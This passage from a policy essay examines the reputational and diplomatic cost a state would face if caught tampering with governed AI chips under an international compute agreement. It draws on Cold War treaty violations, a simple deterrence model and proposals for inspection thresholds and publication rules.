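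| Reversed? | Yes | Partly at best | No | No |

Good public evidence mainly helped other governments agree on the charge sooner. The evidence was best on Crimea, and Russia still kept the territory, but the General Assembly voted on the matter nine days after the annexation. By contrast, the United States first raised the 9M729 missile with Russia in May 2013, according to NATO (2019), and the allies did not jointly endorse the charge until December 2018. In the meantime, even well-informed outsiders had doubts. The Moscow Times (2017) quoted Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, as fairly confident that this was not "a blatant, deliberate violation."

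What the violator wanted from its accuser seems to have mattered more. The United States tried to use arms control agreements as leverage against both the radar and the missile. In 1988 it refused to conclude START while the radar stood, and Asia Times credits the Soviet retreat to President Bush's decision to keep his predecessor's condition. In 2018 Washington linked the extension of New START to the 9M729 missile, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The Congressional Research Service reported that October that the United States still insisted Russia resolve the issue before arms control could move forward. But in February 2021 a new American president extended New START with the missile still deployed.

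Gorbachev wanted START more than an unfinished radar. Putin had much less reason to give up the missile, because, according to NATO, he had said publicly as early as 2007 that he wanted to leave the INF Treaty. Michael Krepon speculated in Arms Control Wonk that Russia's generals wanted to win back what Gorbachev had conceded. The United States also wanted New START to continue, so its threat to let the treaty lapse was not very credible.

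The radar was also the only one of the four violations that the violator could undo before gaining anything from it. A government that had already used tampered chips to train a powerful model would be in a position more like Russia's in Crimea.

All four cases involve the Soviet Union or its successor, Russia, which had far fewer trading partners than the United States or China has. Nobody has yet caught a government breaking a chip agreement. Any forecast for the United States or China is therefore an inference from these cases and from how much other countries need them.

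### Allies

If inspectors proved that the US government had opened thousands of its chips to escape the limits, American allies would probably protest but remain allies. Japan, South Korea and most of NATO rely on American forces for their defense, and they would still have no replacement for those forces after the violation. Some might be privately relieved that the United States had more computing power than its rivals had thought.

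Allies that had accepted the same limits would have a stronger grievance. If Japan had told its own AI companies to stay below an agreed amount of computation while American companies secretly exceeded it, Japan would have fallen behind because it trusted the United States. Schmidt found that the other members of a treaty react when a state leaves it, while outsiders do not, which suggests that such allies would respond most strongly.

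Allies also have more leverage over chips than over defense. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. In principle these countries could hold up American orders until Washington accepted new inspections. Taiwan would be very unlikely to try, since it depends on the United States for protection against China. Allies would more likely build extra computing capacity of their own and ask to send their own inspectors next time. The request for inspectors would be a fairly small reputational cost.

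China has much less to lose among allies because it has so few. Its only formal defense treaty is with North Korea. Russia and Pakistan are close partners with few alternatives, and both would be slow to accept an accusation that suited Washington. None of the three seems at all likely to leave China over altered chips.

China's losses would come from closer alliances among other countries. Japan, Australia and the Philippines might cooperate more closely with the United States if they learned that China had secretly trained a model with military uses. Blandford describes this kind of reaction to a threat, and here it would probably come mostly from fear of the model rather than from the broken promise. Among both powers' existing allies, dependence would probably outweigh distrust.

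### Partners and buyers

A government's opening of chips in its own data centers is not evidence that it rigs the chips it exports. A Brazilian bank that buys American processors, for example, would learn little about its own equipment from an inspectors' report on a laboratory in Nevada. The NSA's interception of routers, by contrast, gave foreign customers a direct reason to worry about what they had bought.

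Companies that relied on the sealed enclosures to protect their own secrets would have more reason to worry. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how governed chips could let people in another country use a developer's AI model without letting them copy it. They note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. If inspectors reported that the Chinese government could open the enclosures, any foreign developer with a model running in China would have to assume that the government could take it. Chinese and European developers with models running in the United States would have to assume the same if inspectors reported that the US government could open the enclosures there.

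Those developers would probably withdraw their models or wait for a better enclosure. This could be one of the fastest and most damaging consequences of exposure, but it would be only partly reputational. The developers would also be reacting to proof that the enclosure could be breached, which would worry them even if a government had opened the chips in an authorized test.

Ordinary buyers' responses would depend mainly on whether they had another supplier. If the United States were the violator, governments that wanted to switch would mostly have to turn to China, whose manufacturers might not have enough chips to spare. If China were the violator, buyers could turn to American companies but might need a US export license. Either switch would require adapting software written for a particular kind of chip. Countries that could afford it would probably buy chips from both, as many were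 already inclined to do.

The United States and China also have little chip trade left to cut. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not moving. An American threat to stop those sales after a violation would therefore be weak.

Swing states would have to believe the charge before distrust could affect their decisions. An American accusation against China could backfire among people who distrust Washington, as the American accusation against Russia did in Chaudoin and Lim's experiment. They did not test an accusation by China. In their data, trust in the United States was lowest in Turkey and highest in India, so a charge against Washington might be easiest to believe in Turkey. India also has a border dispute with China, so its government might accept a charge against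 Beijing more readily than Indonesia's would.

Even states that believed the accusation might not respond to it. After Russia annexed Crimea, Turkey and Saudi Arabia voted against Russia and then made major deals with it. A swing state that bought chips or cloud services from the violator might just use the scandal to ask for a lower price, as China may have done with Russian gas.

### Negotiations

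The rival power could leave the agreement, demand tougher inspections or carry on. Its choice would probably depend partly on which country was ahead in AI.

If the United States were ahead and China cheated to catch up, the United States would be tempted to leave the agreement because it could expect to do fairly well in an open race. American opponents of the agreement would also say they had predicted the cheating. If the United States cheated instead, China would have more reason to stay, since leaving would mean racing a stronger opponent that already had a head start. It could demand something in return for staying, such as inspections of American military data centers or access to better chips. Relatedly, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a lagging state may prefer to bargain early for guarantees about the balance of power, while it still has leverage.

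This reasoning could fail if the violation had already erased the lead, or if leaders were too angry or too worried about looking weak to calculate this way. It also depends on each side knowing who is ahead.

Governments can demand tougher inspections more easily than they can enforce them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders and officials unsuccessfully pressed Moscow to close its program. Later talks on access to Russia's military laboratories ended in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Western experts gained access to many of the civilian plants, largely because the United States and the European Union were paying to convert them to peaceful work.

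Neither the United States nor China needs money badly enough to let inspectors into a secret data center in exchange. The victim would have to offer something else, most obviously equal access to its own sites, which was a sticking point in the talks with Russia. Tougher inspections would therefore probably start with commercial data centers, where both sides have less to hide, even if the violation happened in a military one.

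States keep cooperating after a violation more often than the anger it provokes might suggest. After Russia seized Crimea, the Obama administration tried to isolate it while continuing to work with it on nuclear weapons. World Politics Review's *Despite Rift, U.S. and Russia Seek to Keep Arms Control on Track* called Russian cooperation a prerequisite for almost any meaningful progress against proliferation in Iran and elsewhere. According to SIPRI, the United States and Russia continued to implement New START in 2014.

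New cooperation suffered more than existing agreements. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, wrote in 2015 that disputes over Crimea, the INF Treaty, Syria and missile defense had halted progress on arms control. In late 2014, Congress voted to cut funding for a program to secure Russian nuclear material after Russian officials showed interest in ending the program. It is impossible to say how much of this came from broken promises. But it seems reasonable to guess that old agreements would also survive, and new ones stall, if chip tampering were exposed.

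The United States and China extended their trade truce despite alleged shortfalls in their trade deals, but only by two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also said that China was delivering less rare earth material than it had promised.

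A short extension can be a mild form of harder terms, since it gives a doubtful partner less time to take advantage. Bessent, however, said the two sides needed more time to see what they could achieve. A late delivery of farm goods is far less alarming than a secret AI program, but a chip agreement that survived a violation might well continue the same way, with frequent renewals and an argument before each one.

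The two governments would have other projects to protect. That same month they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and their new Board of Trade began operating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A government that caught the other cheating could suspend either project as a linkage penalty, but it might need the crisis channel most just then.

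### Retaliation "through other channels"

Some proposals for governed chips assume a strong response to cheating. Aarne and Petrie describe a verification-based agreement, in which owners use the chips to prove what they have done with them, but the chips do not block forbidden uses. They assume that if a state violates the rules or refuses to prove its compliance, others will "retaliate through other channels." As part of this, the other states would probably stop complying too, which would make the world more dangerous for everyone.

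They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the limits and race. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over an AI system. A power has no reason to cheat if

W × (1 − d) × v < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and v is the chance that the first to cheat would win if no catastrophe happened.

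Aarne and Petrie suggest that W might be at most 1.5 and d at least 0.1. At those values, cheating is worthwhile only if v is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. If inspectors catch the cheater quickly, v should be close to 50 percent, which makes cheating worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, about a third less than complying.

This partly answers Iklé's complaint that restoring the balance leaves a cheater no worse off. In the model, matching the violation hurts the cheater, because an open race is dangerous for both sides. The threat to match it is also believable, because the victim would be protecting itself by refusing to be the only side bound by the treaty.

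But the result depends on what the potential cheater believes. If a government values winning at 2 and dismisses the risk of catastrophe, any chance of winning above 50 percent will tempt it to cheat. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their conclusion is sensitive to the value of winning. They defend the figure for catastrophe partly by arguing that governments would not seek such an agreement unless they saw serious risks. That may be true when they sign, but a later government could see the risks differently.

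The model has no term for reputation. A rough way to add one is to subtract 0.1, a tenth of the value of the agreement, from the cheater's payoff. It matters a good deal whether a cheater that won the race would still suffer this loss. In the model, the winner becomes securely dominant, so it would have little need for other countries' trust.

| Value of winning (W), with d = 0.1 | Cheating pays if v is above: no reputational cost | Cost of 0.1 whatever happens | Cost of 0.1 only if the cheater loses the race without a catastrophe |
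|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 81% | 76% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% | 58% |

If winning makes reputation irrelevant, a reputational cost of this size hardly changes the decision. But real AI competition may have no clear end. The leading country would then still need partners, which would make the larger effect more plausible.

Almost all the deterrence in this proposal therefore comes from retaliation. The rival stops complying because it refuses to be the only one bound by the limits, and it would stop even if it had never trusted the violator. Tariffs or a canceled summit would be further retaliation or a linkage penalty.

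Reputation would matter more later, when the violator offered to accept the limits again and its rival had to decide whether to believe the offer and how many extra inspections to demand. It would also matter more to countries with few advanced chips. Chile has no large AI program, so it could not frighten Washington or Beijing by threatening to leave a chip agreement. It could only refuse the violator's next proposal, ask for better terms, or join others in a linkage penalty.

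Aarne and Petrie mention "various forms of retaliation" but say little about which countries would take part. NATO's cautious response to the 9M729 suggests that many might not.

### The case for a high cost

Advanced AI would be a new field for arms control, and a government with a short record has little to set against one violation. A simple rule for estimating reliability, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, shows the effect. An observer who starts with no information estimates the chance that a state will keep its next promise as

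(promises kept + 1) / (promises observed + 2).

If the state has kept 40 similar promises, the estimate is 41/42, or about 98 percent. One violation lowers it only to 41/43, or about 95 percent. If the state has kept just two, one violation lowers the estimate from 75 to 60 percent.

Concealment could do more damage than the violation itself. Suppose inspectors had certified a great power's compliance for 40 months, then discovered that its engineers knew how to open the chips and reseal them perfectly. Nobody could be sure that the 40 clean reports were accurate. An observer who discarded them and counted only the proven violation would lower the estimated chance of compliance from 98 to 33 percent. A state that openly left the agreement would not cast this doubt on its past compliance.

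The violation would also threaten many countries at once, because an AI system built for cyberattacks could attack any country with computers. Any smaller states that had limited their own AI programs in return for the great powers' promises would have a direct grievance as well.

Exposure would do the most damage if inspectors found thousands of altered chips and government orders to alter them while the program was still running. None of the four earlier cases was like this, so observers who judge by their mild consequences may underestimate the reaction.

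### The case for a low cost

The United States and China would sign a chip agreement, with its seals, sensors and inspectors, because each distrusts the other and expects it to be tempted to cheat. If one of them did cheat, its rival would have little trust left to lose. Guzman's model implies that other governments might not be very surprised either, if they thought almost any great power would cheat for a lead in AI.

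If the violator denied the charge, abandoning the denial later might also do it little harm. Putin said publicly that the armed men in Crimea were local. Six weeks later, he said he had never hidden the Russian military's role from his foreign colleagues, according to TASS, Russia's state news agency. By then, other governments had decided how to treat Russia.

Most countries would also have practical reasons to move on. They need American protection, Chinese goods or both, and the next agreement on AI would be nearly worthless without both powers. If the violation had produced a much better AI model, some governments would want access to it and might pay the violator for it.

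The argument that exposure would do the violator little harm fits the historical record better, especially for allies and the rival power. The argument that it would do serious harm is most convincing for countries that had limited their own AI programs under the agreement and companies that had trusted the enclosures with their models. These groups might be small at first, but they would grow if the agreement spread and more countries came to depend on it, and the likely harm from breaking it would grow too.

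### Raising the cost

Negotiators could try to increase the penalty before anyone cheats. Most measures would raise q, the chance that others expose the violation and believe the charge. These measures would do less to raise R, the reputational cost once others believe the charge, because they would not make any country less dependent on the violator.

No neutral body had the job of ruling on the Budapest Memorandum, although such a ruling would be the most obvious measure of exposure. The first UN resolution declaring that Russia had violated the memorandum came some time after the 2014 vote on Crimea, according to Ukrinform's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Crimea*. That judgment still came from governments casting political votes.

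The choice of inspectors could make a finding harder to dismiss. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc should have a representative on site at the factories that make governed chips. If data centers had the same arrangement, people nominated by the accused country's friends would also examine the evidence. If they signed the report, a swing state would have much less reason to suspect an American or Chinese plot. Paul Warnke's testimony on Krasnoyarsk was similarly persuasive because he usually defended arms control.

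Such inspectors might also refuse to sign because their governments told them not to, so the agreement should let a majority publish its finding and attach any dissent. Intelligence agencies would probably supply many of the tips, as Aarne and Petrie expect, but the published case would be more convincing if it rested on what the inspectors found themselves.

Agreeing on thresholds beforehand would limit arguments about what counts as a violation. Russian officials called the 9M729 dispute a "technical" matter, according to Krepon, and a government caught with opened chips could say the same. Missing chips would be a particular problem, because a government could move chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction and explain any period when a chip was switched off. The parties could also agree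 that having more than a certain number of chips missing without explanation is a breach, whoever took them.

Setting the number of confirmed cases needed to declare a breach would be difficult, because a threshold high enough to prevent false accusations could let a serious violation through. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examine a random one in every thousand new devices, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. The same arithmetic applies to chips already in use. But if the agreement required five confirmed cases, the chance of finding that many in the sample would be less than half a percent.

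The parties could avoid this by using two thresholds. One confirmed case of tampering would give inspectors the right to check every chip in the same data center, and a larger number of cases there would count as a breach. Refusing to allow the wider search would also count as a breach.

Publication rules would determine when the rest of the world learned of a violation. If the accuser chooses when to publish, the accused can call the timing political, which was a weakness of the American charge about Lop Nur. A fixed schedule would make that objection harder to raise. For instance, inspectors could give the accused government 30 days to explain a confirmed finding in private, then publish the evidence together with the government's reply.

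The private period before public exposure would be useful because a government may be more willing to repair a small violation if it can do so quietly. Soviet officials found it harder to give up the Krasnoyarsk radar while Washington was denouncing them in public. But the period would need a firm deadline, because the long private protests over Soviet biological weapons achieved little.

The parties could raise R more directly by writing the harder terms into the original agreement. A confirmed breach might automatically double the number of inspections for five years and shorten the time between renewals. A country like Indonesia could then get better safeguards without confronting a great power alone. The violator could still refuse, but it would be openly breaking a second promise and could not claim that the evidence was unclear. Great powers would be most likely to accept such a clause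 at the start, when each expects the other to get caught.
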